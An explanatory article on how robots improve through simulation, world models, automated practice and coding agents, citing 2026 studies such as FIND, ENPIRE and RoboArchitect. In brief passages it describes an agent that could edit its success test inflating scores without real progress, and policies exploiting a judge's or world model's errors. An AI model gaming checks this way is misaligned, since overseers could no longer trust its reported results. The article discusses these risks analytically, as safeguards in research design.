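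*Learning to Fold* (2026), a report by the winner of the online round of a 2026 garment-folding competition, describes a gap between simulation and reality that was far too large for direct transfer. Cameras, robot mechanics and fabric all behaved differently. Vision was fragile even within the simulator, where shrinking the camera image in two steps instead of one, a change almost invisible to a person, sharply reduced the success rate. The entrant had spent three months on the simulation but had little more than a week for the transfer, so the failure shows that a quick transfer is difficult but doesn't rule out a careful one.

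The quality of the simulator probably accounts for some of the difference. In *Enabling Robust Cloth Manipulation via Inference-Time Simulator-in-the-Loop Refinement* (2026), a robot reconstructs the cloth from camera images and tests movements in a simulator before making them. It folded a cloth diagonally in 9 of 10 trials, compared with 5 of 10 with a more general simulator and 3 of 10 with the original policy alone. Ten trials are too few to be sure that the choice of simulator mattered, but the improvement over the original policy is less likely to be luck.

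*ClothDojo* (2026) used human demonstrations and corrections to train a policy that then produced nearly 8,000 successful simulated runs by itself. Policies trained on those runs did better than policies trained directly on the human data, but most of the models tested still had trouble with garments they hadn't been trained on.

Building a simulator that matches reality can take days or months for each task, as Jiaheng Hu, a doctoral student at the University of Texas at Austin, explains in AIhub's *How can robots acquire skills through interactions with the physical world?* (2026). His method, SLAC, uses a rough simulator only to learn a set of safe, orderly movements. The robot then practises the task in the real world by choosing from these movements, so it needs fewer attempts and is less likely to break itself. The robot learned to wipe a whiteboard, clean a table and sweep rubbish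 into a bag, each within an hour of real-world practice and with a success rate above 80 per cent.

### Learning the simulator from data

Engineers can also let a neural network learn how the world behaves. A *world model* takes the current situation and a proposed action and predicts what will happen next:

$$\hat{s}_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t).$$

In training, the network takes a recorded moment and the action that followed, predicts the next moment, and adjusts its weights to reduce the error. Nobody has to write equations for cloth, because the recordings show how cloth moves. Robot recordings are scarce, so researchers also use videos of people, as Nvidia did for *DreamDojo* (2026), a general-purpose world model for robots.

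A robot can use a learned world model to compare several movements before making one, without necessarily changing its policy. A training program can also use the model to improve the policy. It starts from a real camera image and uses the policy to generate a movement. The world model predicts the result, and a value function rates it. The program can then calculate the movement's advantage and update the policy, much as it would after a real attempt. A system called RISE works this way, using separate networks for the prediction and the rating.

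Errors in a learned model's predictions can accumulate, because each predicted moment becomes the input for the next. Aljalbout and colleagues list this among the main problems of world models, along with poor results in new surroundings and the large amount of data they need. However, a model learned from real recordings may have a smaller reality gap than a hand-built simulator.

The errors become more harmful once a policy trains on them. Suppose a program proposes 1,000 ways of moving the cup, of which 20 would put it in the sink. The world model correctly predicts success for 18 of those, but also wrongly predicts it for 2 per cent of the other 980, which is about 20 movements. The model is right about 98 per cent of the time, yet more than half of the 38 movements it predicts will succeed would fail. Training then makes the policy more likely to use all 38. If the model wrongly predicts,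 for example, that cups can pass through the edge of the sink, the policy may come to rely on that error because it leads to the highest predicted scores.

A hand-built simulator has the same weakness, but a learned one can fail in places nobody anticipated. Han and colleagues point out that a better policy may also reach situations for which the world model has little data, where its predictions are least reliable, so they don't accept realistic-looking video as evidence of useful training. Some systems check imagined attempts before using them or give less weight to uncertain predictions. Others keep collecting real attempts with the new policy and retrain the world model on them. None of this helps if the recordings leave out something essential. For example, a full cup and an empty one may look the same on camera, and extra imagined practice can't reveal the difference in weight.

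### Using videos of people to correct a robot's mistakes

*Learning from Failure* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces Dynamics-Guided Action Correction (DGAC), which replaces the expert corrections used in methods such as Recap with predictions from a world model.

The team first trained a policy, a world model and a value function on about a million samples from videos of people handling objects. To make the videos useful for a robot, the team described each human movement by the position and angle of the wrist and how far the hand was closed, which a gripper can copy. The world model predicts a compact set of visual features and the paths of points in three-dimensional space, rather than video.

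People and robots still move differently, so a robot then spent three hours trying simple actions chosen by a vision-language model, such as closing a drawer. The team used the roughly 400 attempts to adjust the world model and the value function. The attempts included failures, which are rare in the human videos. People then recorded 25 demonstrations of each task by teleoperation, which the team used to train the starting policy.

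Each round of improvement began with 20 real attempts. For a moment in a failed attempt, the program looked for a similar moment in a successful one and used it to generate several alternative movements. Copying the successful movement directly wouldn't do, because the cup might be a few centimetres further away. The world model $f$ predicted the result of each alternative $a^{(n)}$ from the recorded situation $o$, and the program kept the one that the value function $V$ rated highest:

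$$a^\star = \arg\max_{a^{(n)}} V\left(f(o, a^{(n)})\right).$$

This movement replaced the original one in the training data. The program skipped moments for which it found no similar enough success. The team then updated the policy using good and bad labels, as in Recap, and ran a second round.

The average success rate over seven tasks on two robots rose from 40.0 to 81.0 per cent. The detailed comparison covers the five tasks done by a mobile robot called Stretch, such as putting socks in a drawer and taking a drink out of a microwave. Each policy had 15 trials per task.

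| Method | How it uses experience | Average success, five tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Copies the 25 demonstrations only | 41.3% |
| SWIM | Chooses actions whose predicted result looks most like a goal | 49.3% |
| LPB | Steers actions towards a similar goal | 60.0% |
| Advantage-weighted regression | Copies highly rated actions more strongly | 60.0% |
| Recap without human corrections | Labels actions as good or bad | 61.3% |
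| RISE without human corrections | Adds imagined attempts | 76.0% |
| DGAC | Replaces failed actions with predicted corrections | 85.3% |

DGAC succeeded in 64 of 75 trials (85.3 per cent) and RISE in 57 (76 per cent), a difference that could be due to chance. When Chen and colleagues gave a RISE-style method the same models and robot data as DGAC, it succeeded in 70.7 per cent of trials. The comparison with Recap is weak evidence about Physical Intelligence's full system, which uses expert corrections and hundreds of attempts per task. But it suggests that labels alone help little with 40 attempts, since they can discourage a bad movement without supplying a better one.

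The most direct test of the world model used 30 situations in which the robot had failed. The researchers put the robot and the objects back in place each time and tried the movements that the model had ranked highest, in the middle and lowest. The robot recovered in 19 of the 30 cases with the highest-ranked movement, 10 with the middle one and 1 with the lowest. The model's ranking therefore helped predict which movements would work, but even its first choice failed more than a third of the time.

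When the team chose randomly among the alternatives, the final policy did worse than with no corrections, succeeding in 52.0 per cent of trials compared with 62.7 per cent. The program also made some of the errors that make world models risky. In eight of 37 failed attempts that the researchers examined, the task had become impossible to complete, yet 18 per cent of the moments after the mistake passed all the checks and entered the training data. These moments made up about 7 per cent of all corrections, too few to prevent a large overall gain.

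The human videos mattered a great deal. Without them, the final success rate on the five tasks fell to 52.0 per cent. Pretraining on a similar amount of teleoperated robot data instead gave 61.3 per cent, still lower than with the videos. This may be because the videos show more kinds of objects and homes, but the datasets also differ in other ways. DGAC can only correct short movements, and it works best when the robot is already close to succeeding.

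### The jobs that people keep

In the walking recipe, software resets the scene, scores every step and updates the policy, and the robot needs no demonstration to start learning. People still choose the task, build the simulated robot and its surroundings, write the reward and choose which version of the policy runs on the real robot. They usually also set the range of the randomised physics, although Aljalbout and colleagues describe a method that widens it automatically as the policy improves.

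A learned world model saves people from writing the physics, but they did more of the daily work in the human-video study than in the walking recipe. The project page, which has the study's earlier title, *Robot Self-Improvement via Human-Video Dynamics Models*, says the robot improved "without human intervention". The paper specifies that nobody corrected the robot's movements during the improvement rounds. People still chose the seven tasks, recorded 175 demonstrations, reset the scene for about 280 practice attempts and labelled each attempt as a success or a failure, so they also supplied the reward.

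## How much human work remains when a robot practises?

Even when nobody steers a practising robot, a person usually has to stay beside it to put the objects back after each attempt and note whether it succeeded. In *Find Something You Can't Do*, Yuan Fang, Zechu Li and colleagues at the Technical University of Darmstadt describe a system they built, called FIND, that does most of both jobs.

FIND controls one robot arm at a table with two cubes, a bowl, a drawer, a mug and a mug tree. It practises four pairs of tasks, and the two tasks in each pair undo each other. The arm puts a cube into the bowl and takes it out, stacks and unstacks the cubes, opens and closes the drawer, and hangs the mug on the tree and takes it off.

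### The next task replaces the reset

Researchers have been trying to get rid of manual resets for years. A 2017 method, Leave No Trace, trained a second policy to undo what the first had done. In a more recent system, Robot-Trains-Robot, a second robot does the resetting. But Fang's team argues that restoring a scene after any possible failure can be harder than the task itself, so a robot that could learn to do it might already have most of the skill it is supposed to learn.

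FIND leaves the scene as it is and looks for a task to practise there. Before each attempt, a vision-language model, which reads images and text but doesn't control the arm, uses a camera image to locate everything in the scene. Rules that people wrote in advance then determine which of the eight tasks are possible. For example, the arm can't hang up a mug that is already on the tree.

Among the possible tasks, FIND favours those at which the robot has recently done badly. If $\hat{p}_i$ is the success rate in the last 20 attempts at task $i$, and $F$ is the set of tasks that the scene allows, then the weight of a task and its chance of selection are

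$$w_i = \max(\varepsilon,\; 1-\hat{p}_i), \qquad P(i) = \frac{w_i}{\sum_{j \in F} w_j}.$$

Suppose both cubes are on the table, the drawer is closed and the mug is on the tree. With invented success rates, the calculation looks like this:

| Possible task | Successes in last 20 attempts | Weight | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a cube into the bowl | 18 | 0.1 | 8% |
| Stack the cubes | 10 | 0.5 | 42% |
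| Open the drawer | 16 | 0.2 | 17% |
| Take the mug off the tree | 12 | 0.4 | 33% |

The small minimum weight $\varepsilon$ keeps the robot practising tasks it already does reliably, so the system can detect if the robot's performance on them drops. Once the arm has stacked the cubes, stacking is no longer possible but unstacking is, so FIND calculates new probabilities for the new scene.

The weights mainly affect how much time each pair of tasks gets, so they have less influence than one would expect from the formula. The arm has to take the mug off the tree before it can hang it up again, so successful hangings and removals stay roughly equal in number. If hanging succeeds 40 per cent of the time and removal 80 per cent, the arm needs an average of 2.5 attempts to hang the mug and 1.25 to remove it. Two thirds of its practice with the mug then goes to hanging, whatever the weights.

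A task the robot never succeeds at would keep the maximum weight forever, so Fang's team assumes the robot can already do every task some of the time.

### Two photographs decide the score

When the attempt ends, the vision-language model compares photographs from before and after it to judge whether the robot did what the instruction asked. The first photograph is needed because an open drawer counts as a success only if the drawer started closed. The judgement goes into the task's record of 20 attempts and also serves as the reward for training a small residual network, while the large VLA, a version of π0.5, stays frozen.

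Fang's team tested five vision-language models on 100 pairs of photographs that people had labelled. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra judged all 100 correctly, and the others got between 95 and 98 right. GPT-5.6 Terra also correctly identified which tasks were possible in 96 of 100 scenes, so the team used it for both jobs. Despite the perfect score on 100 pairs, its true error rate could still be almost 4 per cent, which would mean about 17 wrong verdicts in a practice run of 456 attempts.

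A fixed set of photographs is also an easier test than practice, where the policy can drift towards whatever the judge wrongly accepts, such as the cup balanced on the rim of the sink. A comparison at the end of training is more reassuring, with the automatic judge putting the success rate at 70.4 per cent and people who assessed separate trials putting it at 71.9 per cent. If the robot had learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, the judge's figure should have been clearly higher. This check isn't perfect, because the two figures come from different attempts and the judge's false passes and false failures could cancel out.

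### Thirty interventions in six hours

Before practice, the robot succeeded in 55 per cent of attempts on average over the eight tasks. After practice, it succeeded in 71.9 per cent, averaged over five separate training runs, so it still failed more than one attempt in four. People judged 20 trials of each task for each run, 800 in all. The paper gives no margin of error for the 71.9 per cent. If the trials were independent, the margin would be about 3 percentage points either way. But trials from the same run share a policy, and the judge's figure had a standard deviation of 4.6 points between runs. If the human figure varied as much, the true average could plausibly be anywhere from 66 to 78 per cent. Even 66 per cent is well above 55, so the improvement is real.

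The team counted human interventions in one six-hour run that it describes as representative. The robot made 456 attempts, and people had to rearrange the scene 30 times, about once every 12 minutes. In 21 cases the robot had dropped an object in an awkward position, in seven it couldn't separate objects, and in two an object was out of reach. The longest stretch without help was 48 minutes.

A person resetting the scene after every attempt would have had to step in about 15 times as often, but the robots still need somebody nearby. If each intervention takes a minute, five robots would keep one helper busy for about 40 per cent of the time. Ten robots would keep the helper busy for more than 80 per cent of the time, and would often have to wait for help.

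The interventions also affect what the robot learns. It mostly got stuck in situations that its training data hardly covered, such as a mug lying at an unusual angle. When a person picks up the mug, practice can continue, but the robot misses a chance to learn how to pick it up from that angle.

### Who does which job

The table compares FIND with the 96-robot phone-packaging run in *Learning from Fleet Experience*, which divides the seven jobs differently.

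| Job | FIND | Phone packaging with 96 robots |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the task | People wrote the task list and the rules for what is possible; the machine chose from the list | People |
| Supplying the first competent behaviour | People recorded 50 demonstrations of each task | People recorded demonstrations and corrected the robots |
| Resetting the scene | Mostly the machine; people stepped in 30 times in six hours | People |
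| Judging success | Machine | People |
| Updating the policy | Machine | Machine |
| Deciding whether to keep the update | Nobody; the robot used the newest version automatically | Nobody during practice; new versions went to the robots automatically |
| Designing the procedure as a whole | People | People |

FIND automates the work that recurs with every attempt, but people still do a substantial amount of one-time work before practice starts. The team recorded 400 demonstrations for eight tasks, and the VLA had already been trained on many more. Neither system redesigns its own training procedure, whereas Han and colleagues describe ENPIRE as letting AI agents revise the programs that develop the policy.

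Research also requires human work that a robot in regular use might not need. For each training run, people judged 160 trials, which provided the only independent evidence that the robot had improved. At the practice run's pace of about 47 seconds an attempt, these trials would take around two hours, and the team repeated them at regular intervals.

FIND's approach to resets depends on tasks that undo each other. Fang's team acknowledges that the approach may not extend to tasks that end with nothing useful to do next. A robot can close an open drawer, but it can't reassemble a sliced orange, so a person has to supply a new one.

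### What people do when robots practise in fleets

A robot can't practise packing a phone that is already in its box, so in the 96-robot run, operators had to reset the scene after each attempt. They also had to label the result. The run lasted from 10:37 to 18:30, with an hour's break for lunch. The robots completed about 24 attempts a minute, so the operators had to do about 24 resets and enter about 24 labels a minute.

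On average, only 65 of the 96 robots were carrying out the task at any moment. The pauses totalled about 213 robot-hours, of which technical faults caused only about eight. Much of the rest presumably went on resets, labelling and waiting for a person to do them. More robots can therefore collect more experience without more teachers, but they need more people to reset the task and label the results.

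Human correction also came before the practice and contributed more to the average success rate. Across the study's five tasks, policies trained only on demonstrations succeeded 36.3 per cent of the time. Corrections by human operators raised this to 81.0 per cent, and practice without new corrections then raised it to 97.3 per cent. Practice removed most of the remaining failures. The operators might not have been able to do this, since six operators who did the tasks themselves by remote control had a success rate 16.7 points lower than that of the final policies.

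Practice can also make a policy worse, as happened with the phone-packaging policy when only eight robots practised. With 16 robots, its success rate rose from 79.2 to 86.7 per cent, but only when the program concentrated on moments similar to recent failures. When the robots copied all their successful attempts equally, the rate fell to 64.2 per cent. A system that automatically puts every new version into service can therefore spread a worse policy to the whole fleet unless a person or a reliable test compares it with the old one.

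Learning While Deploying, the system that Wang and colleagues tested on 16 robots, needed even more human work before live practice began. Its stored data included 336.6 hours of demonstrations and 187.9 hours in which operators deliberately explored ways to fail. The live practice lasted four hours, or about 60 robot-hours. People had therefore spent almost nine hours operating robots for every robot-hour of live practice.

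Most of the improvement came before the robots practised live. The average score was 0.76 after training on demonstrations, 0.88 after reinforcement learning on all the stored data, and 0.95 after live practice. The stored data included earlier attempts by robots, so some of the first gain came from robot experience too.

The 95 per cent success rate comes from a final score of 0.95, which combines two measures. For the four shop tasks, it is the share of successful attempts. For the four long tasks, such as making tea or a cocktail, evaluators scored each step separately and gave half a point for a step with a small flaw or one retry. The long tasks averaged 0.91, but that doesn't mean the robot completes 91 per cent of them. If a cocktail takes six steps and each one fails independently 9 per cent of the time, all six succeed in only 57 per cent of attempts. The real completion rate is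 probably higher, because some of the lost points were for minor flaws.

### Learning a new skill without losing an old one

A robot that keeps learning on the job can lose skills it already had, which researchers call *catastrophic forgetting*. All the skills of a policy share the same weights. If a robot arm that can move cups trains only on drawers, training changes the weights in whatever way reduces errors with drawers. Nothing in the new data shows that the arm is getting worse at gripping cups.

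The usual remedy is *experience replay*, which means mixing old recordings into the new training data. In a simple form, the program minimises

$$L = L_{\text{new}} + \lambda L_{\text{old}},$$

where $L_{\text{new}}$ is the error on the new task, $L_{\text{old}}$ is the error on the old recordings, and $\lambda$ sets how much the old recordings count. If $\lambda$ is zero, the arm can forget the cup entirely without any increase in $L$.

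Two recent papers suggest that replaying old data during training can limit forgetting in VLAs. *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?* (2026) finds severe forgetting when a VLA trains on one set of real-world demonstrations after another, but good results over a sequence of ten tasks once replay is added. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) finds almost no forgetting with replay, even with a surprisingly small store of old data. The papers still disagree about how far to trust the reassuring results, since the first argues that existing tests systematically underestimate forgetting. Ten tasks are also far fewer than a household robot would need.

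The systems described above limit forgetting in several ways. FIND never changes the VLA and keeps returning to all eight tasks. Learning While Deploying takes about half of each training batch from stored data, and during live practice it freezes the part of the policy that processes images and language.

Forgetting also creates more testing work. If a robot has 100 skills and each needs 20 trials after an update, the 2,000 trials would take one robot about 26 hours at FIND's pace. Automatic judging would help a lot if the judge is reliable on all 100 skills.

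### The robot kindergarten in Beijing

A "robot kindergarten" that opened in Beijing on 1 September 2026 goes further and tries to do without human demonstrations. It is a joint project of Tashan Technology, a Chinese maker of touch sensors, and a team from Openmind led by Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning who won the 2024 Turing Award. It has zones for testing, learning and interaction, according to People's Daily Online's *'Robot kindergarten' opens in Beijing* (2026).

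If a robot at the kindergarten walks into a wall, it records the collision and tries something else. Kris De Asis, a senior researcher at Openmind, told Global Times (2026), a Chinese state newspaper, that the behaviour of many of today's robots is largely fixed after training. The aim is for robots to keep adapting to objects and situations that weren't in their training. He said that learning this way is slower than imitation at first, and that robots also have to be sturdy enough to survive their mistakes.

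The only performance figure in the Global Times report comes from De Asis himself, who said a small spider-like robot learned to move forward in about 40 minutes without prior knowledge. At 50 decisions a second, that would be 120,000 decisions, far fewer than the tens of millions of interactions a two-legged robot typically needs to learn a stable gait. But the tasks are hardly comparable. De Asis called the spider's task narrowly defined and said a humanoid has to deal with many more variables, including balance and energy use.

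The kindergarten doesn't seem to have published any results yet, which is unsurprising so soon after it opened. The newspaper report doesn't mention a paper, a success rate or how often people had to help. The kindergarten opened 37 days after its founders announced the idea, and they have planned seven joint research projects, according to Segye Ilbo, a South Korean newspaper. The projects are to use cheap, easily repaired robots and encourage them to explore. For now, the spider's 40 minutes are an anecdote, but the kindergarten is evidence that serious researchers consider this approach worth trying.

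### When a person is holding the controls

Controlling the robot is an even more basic kind of human work, and public demonstrations sometimes hide it. In an AFP report from a robotics summit in Boston in May 2026, relayed in Mediafax's *Roboții prepară cocktailuri și aleargă la maraton*, Chris Matthieu of the camera maker RealSense said that people remotely control most of the humanoids on show, or that the robots follow very specific routes and tasks. The report gives the example of NEO, which 1X launched in October 2025 as a humanoid for the home. A person standing to one side was controlling it. 1X acknowledged the role of operators in January 2026, when it presented less reliance on them as an advantage of its new system.

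The best-known case is Tesla's event of 10 October 2024, where its Optimus robots danced, served guests and chatted with them. Press reports then revealed that people had controlled much of this remotely, according to Remember Who Did What, an anonymous Japanese website that summarises news coverage. The site reports that Tesla and an Nvidia executive both defended remote control on the grounds that it requires advanced technology and is a step towards autonomy. Both points are reasonable, but they don't answer the complaint that the event made the robots look autonomous. The site's summary is second-hand, so it isn't good evidence of Tesla's exact words.

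A video by Qualia, a small robotics software company, was misleading in another way. It showed a humanoid walking into a kitchen and washing dishes, with a caption about making robots work on real tasks. After viewers became suspicious, its founder, Fabian Kerj, admitted that the humanoid was "not a real robot", according to Futurism's *Google DeepMind Partner Admits Its Video of a Humanoid Robot Is Fake*. He said Qualia builds training infrastructure and doesn't make hardware.

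Even occasional remote control can make a robot look much more reliable than it is. Suppose a chore has ten steps and the robot manages each one 90 per cent of the time. Alone, it finishes the chore in about 35 per cent of attempts. If an operator takes over whenever a step goes wrong, the chore can be finished nearly every time, with the robot doing nine tenths of the steps itself. A viewer who sees only the finished chore can't tell these cases apart, so a fair demonstration needs a count of takeovers, like the intervention count Fang's team published.

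Robot makers often don't say in their videos whether the robot is acting alone. *Who's Holding the Controller?* (2026), a count by the little-known website Token Runner, covers ten such videos. Three, all from Figure, labelled the robot autonomous, and one from AgiBot had a partial label. Five had no label, and the website did not check the tenth. The sample is small, and a missing label doesn't mean that somebody was steering. The labels are also the makers' own claims, and a robot that does act alone may have learned everything it does from human operators.

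## Can AI systems now run the research that improves a robot?

In all the systems described so far, people chose the learning method, wrote the training code and decided what to try next when the robot stopped improving. Some research groups now leave much of this work to *coding agents*, language models that write programs, run them, read the results and revise them. Coding agents already run experiments on other software, where a failed test uses only computing time. After a failed robot experiment, someone or something may also have to reset the equipment, for example by picking up a dropped pin, before the next experiment can start.

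A coding agent can improve a robot by rewriting the training code, which changes the policy's weights, or by rewriting the harness without changing the weights. Both approaches now work on some tasks, but nobody seems to have shown yet that either makes each round of improvement more effective than the last for robots.

### People build the laboratory, agents do the research

*ENPIRE* (Xiao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested the first approach on physical robots. The team, from Nvidia, Carnegie Mellon University and the University of California, Berkeley, built eight identical stations, each with two robot arms, three or four cameras, a computer and its own coding agent.

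For each new task, people and agents first build a small automatic laboratory together, with safety limits, a success test and a reset. If an arm breaks a safety limit, the attempt counts as a failure and the reset begins. The grippers can press with only limited force, so a misaligned pin stalls the unattended arm instead of damaging it.

To get a success test, people record a few minutes of successful and failed attempts and specify how accurate and fast the test must be. The agent then writes a program that distinguishes the successes from the failures. For inserting a pin, the program combines the camera's view of the pin, the height of the gripper and an estimate of the force on it. For fastening a zip tie, it checks from two cameras that the strap passes through the head, because a single view can be misleading.

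The agent also writes the reset, using existing tools for recognising objects, grasping them and planning collision-free movements. The reset often puts the robot back just before the hardest step, so the robot doesn't spend practice time on the easy part. People assess the results and the agent revises its programs until they are good enough.

The team then locks these programs. The agents can run the success test but can't edit it, since an agent that could edit the test might raise the success rate without improving the robot. But locking the test doesn't fix flaws it already had. If the test counts a cup on the rim of the sink as a success, the agents may still find a policy that leaves cups on the rim.

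From this point on, the agents work without human help. Each one reads published research, forms a hypothesis, edits the training code, tries the new policy on its robot and studies the videos and logs. The agents can choose imitation, RL on stored data, live RL or a combination, and the training system can mix in human demonstrations. The agents also share their code and copy changes that worked at other stations.

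In one run on pin insertion, the agents tried dozens of ideas, and a few accounted for most of the progress. The best was a penalty that keeps an RL policy close to the behaviour it learned by imitation, which added 10.8 percentage points to the average success rate. A correction for errors in the arm's controller added 1.3 points, and changing the amount of data per training step added 0.9. Such penalties are an established technique, so the agents' achievement was finding by experiment which known methods work for this task.

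### What the 99 per cent means

The robots worked on four main tasks. In Push-T, the robot must push a T-shaped block into a marked position without picking it up. In the others, it puts pins into holes 4 millimetres wide, seats graphics processors in a motherboard, or picks up a cutting tool and trims the end of a zip tie. Xiao and colleagues report that agents can develop policies with a 99 per cent success rate on such tasks, citing Push-T, the pins and the zip tie as examples.

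The robot gets eight retries, however, and a success on any of them counts. If eight tries were independent and each had a probability $p$ of success, the overall success rate would be

$$1-(1-p)^8.$$

A $p$ of just 44 per cent would be enough for 99 per cent overall. This is only an illustration, because the tries are not independent: the robot continues from wherever its last failure left it, and the team wants the measure to include its ability to recover. Counting later tries is reasonable for inserting a pin, since a second or third try takes only a few seconds. A high overall success rate would be much less reassuring in a task where the first slip breaks the part.

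For pin insertion, the agents had to reach 50 successes in a row. This target is demanding, but an agent that keeps testing can reach it with some luck. A policy that succeeds 95 per cent of the time will produce a run of 50 after about 240 attempts on average. The run therefore shows that the policy is very reliable with retries, but not whether its success rate is 99 per cent or slightly lower.

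Push-T also shows how much harder this research is on hardware. The team compared three agents: OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.7, and Moonshot AI's Kimi Code with Kimi K2.6. In this experiment, the agents wrote control programs with rules for finding and pushing the block, rather than training a neural network. All three solved the task in simulation. Codex and Claude Code reached 95 per cent in about two hours, and Kimi Code took twice as long. Two of the three failed on the real table.

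The simulated block always slides in the same way, so the agent can learn a lot about a new rule from one trial. Real friction varies from trial to trial, so a good rule can fail and a bad one can succeed. In later tasks, the team encouraged the agents to combine rules with trained networks. The sim-to-real gap therefore affects research methods as well as policies, and an agent that makes fast progress in simulation may make slow progress on a robot.

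The harness around the agent also affects its speed. On a simplified version of Push-T, GPT-5.5 in Codex was the fastest combination. Opus 4.7 was slower in its own harness, Claude Code, and slowest in Codex. In another comparison, neither of two agents could look at images directly. One had to write its own code to get information from them, and it solved the task sooner than the other, which could call a separate program to describe them. The calls took time, and the first agent could infer much of what it needed from the other data.

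### Eight robots instead of one

Reaching the full score on Push-T took about five hours with one robot and one agent, and about two hours with eight of each. The same increase cut the time for pin insertion from more than an hour and a half to about 40 minutes. Both speedups were far less than eightfold, and the total robot time used on Push-T rose from about 5 hours to about 16.

The agents cause part of this loss. As the fleet grows, they spend more time reading each other's work, and each robot spends a smaller share of its time moving. Even a single robot often stands idle while its agent reads logs, writes code or waits for the language model to respond.

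The bill for the language model grows even faster. Providers usually charge by the *token*, a short piece of text that the model reads or writes. Token use per minute grew roughly in proportion to the number of agents up to four, then rose sharply at eight. The total tokens needed to produce a successful policy also rose much faster than the time needed fell. A laboratory that wants a quick result may accept this, but one that wants the most skills for its money might do better with several small teams of agents working on different tasks.

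The reported times exclude the joint work on the reset and the success test. Xiao and colleagues treat this as one-time work, which is fair if many robots reuse the result. But each new kind of task needs a new reset and a new test, so a company that wants a thousand skills would have to repeat this work a thousand times unless it can reuse parts of earlier resets and tests. Xiao and colleagues also thank five people for operating the fleet, without specifying what they did.

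### Rewriting the harness and leaving the model alone

ENPIRE's agents also found a way to improve a policy without retraining it. In a simulated kitchen, an agent used motion planning to move the gripper above an object before Nvidia's GR00T, a VLA, took over and grasped it. This raised the success rate, and the same approach later worked with a real cutting tool.

*RoboArchitect* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) makes this kind of change systematically. At the start, the harness only passes the policy's movements on to the robot. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 studies recordings of the attempts, diagnoses the failures and writes a new harness, which can use object detectors and other tools or command the arm directly. The new harness replaces the old one only if it scores higher on the same practice episodes. This process runs for at most five rounds.

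Many of the changes are easy to understand. One policy kept pushing the arm into a juice carton until the carton fell over, so the new harness detects when the arm is stuck and lifts it clear. Without being told to, the coding model made another harness record how high up an object the fingers should close. Closing them at 18 per cent of a carrot's height failed to lift it, while 45 per cent worked for both the carrot and an aubergine.

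Across ten combinations of policy and benchmark, the average score rose from 9.7 to 43.3 per cent on new arrangements of familiar tasks, and from 12.7 to 40.2 per cent on tasks the robots hadn't practised. One benchmark gives partial credit, so these averages are not pure success rates. All the tests took place in simulation.

The largest gains came where the policy had been almost useless. A general-purpose policy called X-VLA never closed the gripper on one simulated robot and scored zero. The coding model's new harness bypassed X-VLA and controlled the arm through code, so the gain came from a different controller rather than better use of the policy. The harness succeeded in 87.5 per cent of trials on new arrangements, compared with 70.8 per cent for a version of X-VLA trained for that benchmark. On new tasks the trained version did better, with 87.5 per cent against 66.7 per cent for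 the harness.

The harness may have less to fix when a policy already performs well. When Wu and colleagues developed one harness for four benchmarks and used it with a specially trained X-VLA on each, the average score rose only from 45.9 to 47.0 per cent.

The same experiment with the general-purpose X-VLA shows a weakness of letting a program decide which version to keep. On one of the four benchmarks, the first redesign had a practice score of 65.8 per cent and scored 45.8 per cent on the separate test. The final version's practice score rose to 68.3 per cent, but its test score fell to 24.0 per cent. Although the average over all four benchmarks still improved, someone who used only the robot in that benchmark would have been better off with the first redesign, and could not have known this from the practice scores.

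*RoboFoundry* (Liang, Liao and colleagues, 2026) also leaves the model's weights unchanged, but it distinguishes repairs for one task from rules for all tasks. For example, when a simulated robot kept trying to pick up a bottle of cleanser that was out of reach, the system added a general rule, with no mention of the bottle or the room, that the robot should move closer before trying again.

The system tests a task repair by running the task again. It tests a general rule against records of repaired failures in other tasks, checking whether the rule would have led to a repair at least as good as the one that worked. Checking records takes fewer resources than running new trials, but it gives weaker evidence because the same language model proposes the rule and judges it, and may make the same mistake both times.

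On EmbodiedBench, a set of 1,128 simulated tasks, the average success rate with GPT-5.5 rose from 56.9 to 72.7 per cent. With task repairs alone, the rate reached 65.5 per cent, so the general rules contributed almost half the gain. The newer GPT-6 Astra started at 71.9 per cent and reached 78.0 per cent.

Liang and colleagues also tried the system on physical robots, after people had supplied the basic skills, such as grasping. A two-armed robot assembled nesting dolls in 7 of 10 trials, compared with 3 of 10 for the VLA alone. If both were equally good, a gap this large would occur by chance almost one time in five. The ten trials include the early failures from which the system learned, so the final version may succeed more than 70 per cent of the time. A robot succeeded in more than 80 per cent of trials with green and pink towels it hadn't practised with, compared with less than 20 per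 cent for the VLA alone, a gap that is harder to attribute to chance, even with ten trials.

### An AI coach instead of an AI researcher

An AI system can also help a robot learn without redesigning anything. *CoachSI* (Tao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that policies often stall halfway through a long task even though they can do every step. For example, a simulated robot may put a croissant in a pan and then never turn on the stove. Policies that stalled this way made no further progress in 97 per cent of cases.

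In CoachSI, a vision-language model looks at the scene and chooses the next step from a prepared list, such as "turn on the front right burner", but never moves the robot itself. Naming the right step made the policy 4.6 times as likely to complete the next part of the task, but only raised its success rate from about 3 to 13 per cent. The team then trained the policy on the successful coached runs, after replacing the step-by-step instructions with the original instruction for the whole task.

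After training, the robot's success rate without a coach rose from 47.4 to 59.3 per cent on 18 simulated tasks. Training on the same amount of additional human demonstrations raised it only to 49.4 per cent, and training on the robot's own uncoached successes raised it to 51.9 per cent. For the best result, the coach had a description of the scene from the simulator. A coach that saw only camera images still raised the success rate to 56.8 per cent.

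The untrained policy did worse with live help from the image-only coach than without any coach, at 41.9 per cent. This is probably because live coaching includes the coach's mistakes, while the training data contain only successful runs. An AI coach that makes mistakes can therefore be useful if a reliable test filters its lessons, as the simulator does in CoachSI.

### Levels of self-improvement

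All these systems improve robots, but only some change how the robots learn. The two surveys cited at the start for their definitions of self-improvement use levels to separate these achievements. Zhou and colleagues assign levels by what a system changes and whether the gain extends to other tasks, while Han and colleagues assign them by how strong the evidence is.

| Level | Zhou and colleagues | Han and colleagues |
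|---|---|---|
| L0 | The system makes no lasting change on its own | The robot adapts during an attempt and loses the change at the reset |
| L1 | It improves its weights or harness for one task, with a fixed learning procedure | The robot keeps a gain that helps in later attempts |
| L2 | It also changes the learning procedure, for one task | The system changes part of its learning process and uses the change in later rounds |
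| L3 | As L1, but the gain extends to several tasks | A controlled test shows that the changed process produces larger gains |
| L4 | As L2, but the gain extends to several tasks | – |
| L5 | As L4, with independent, controlled evidence that improvement has become more effective | – |

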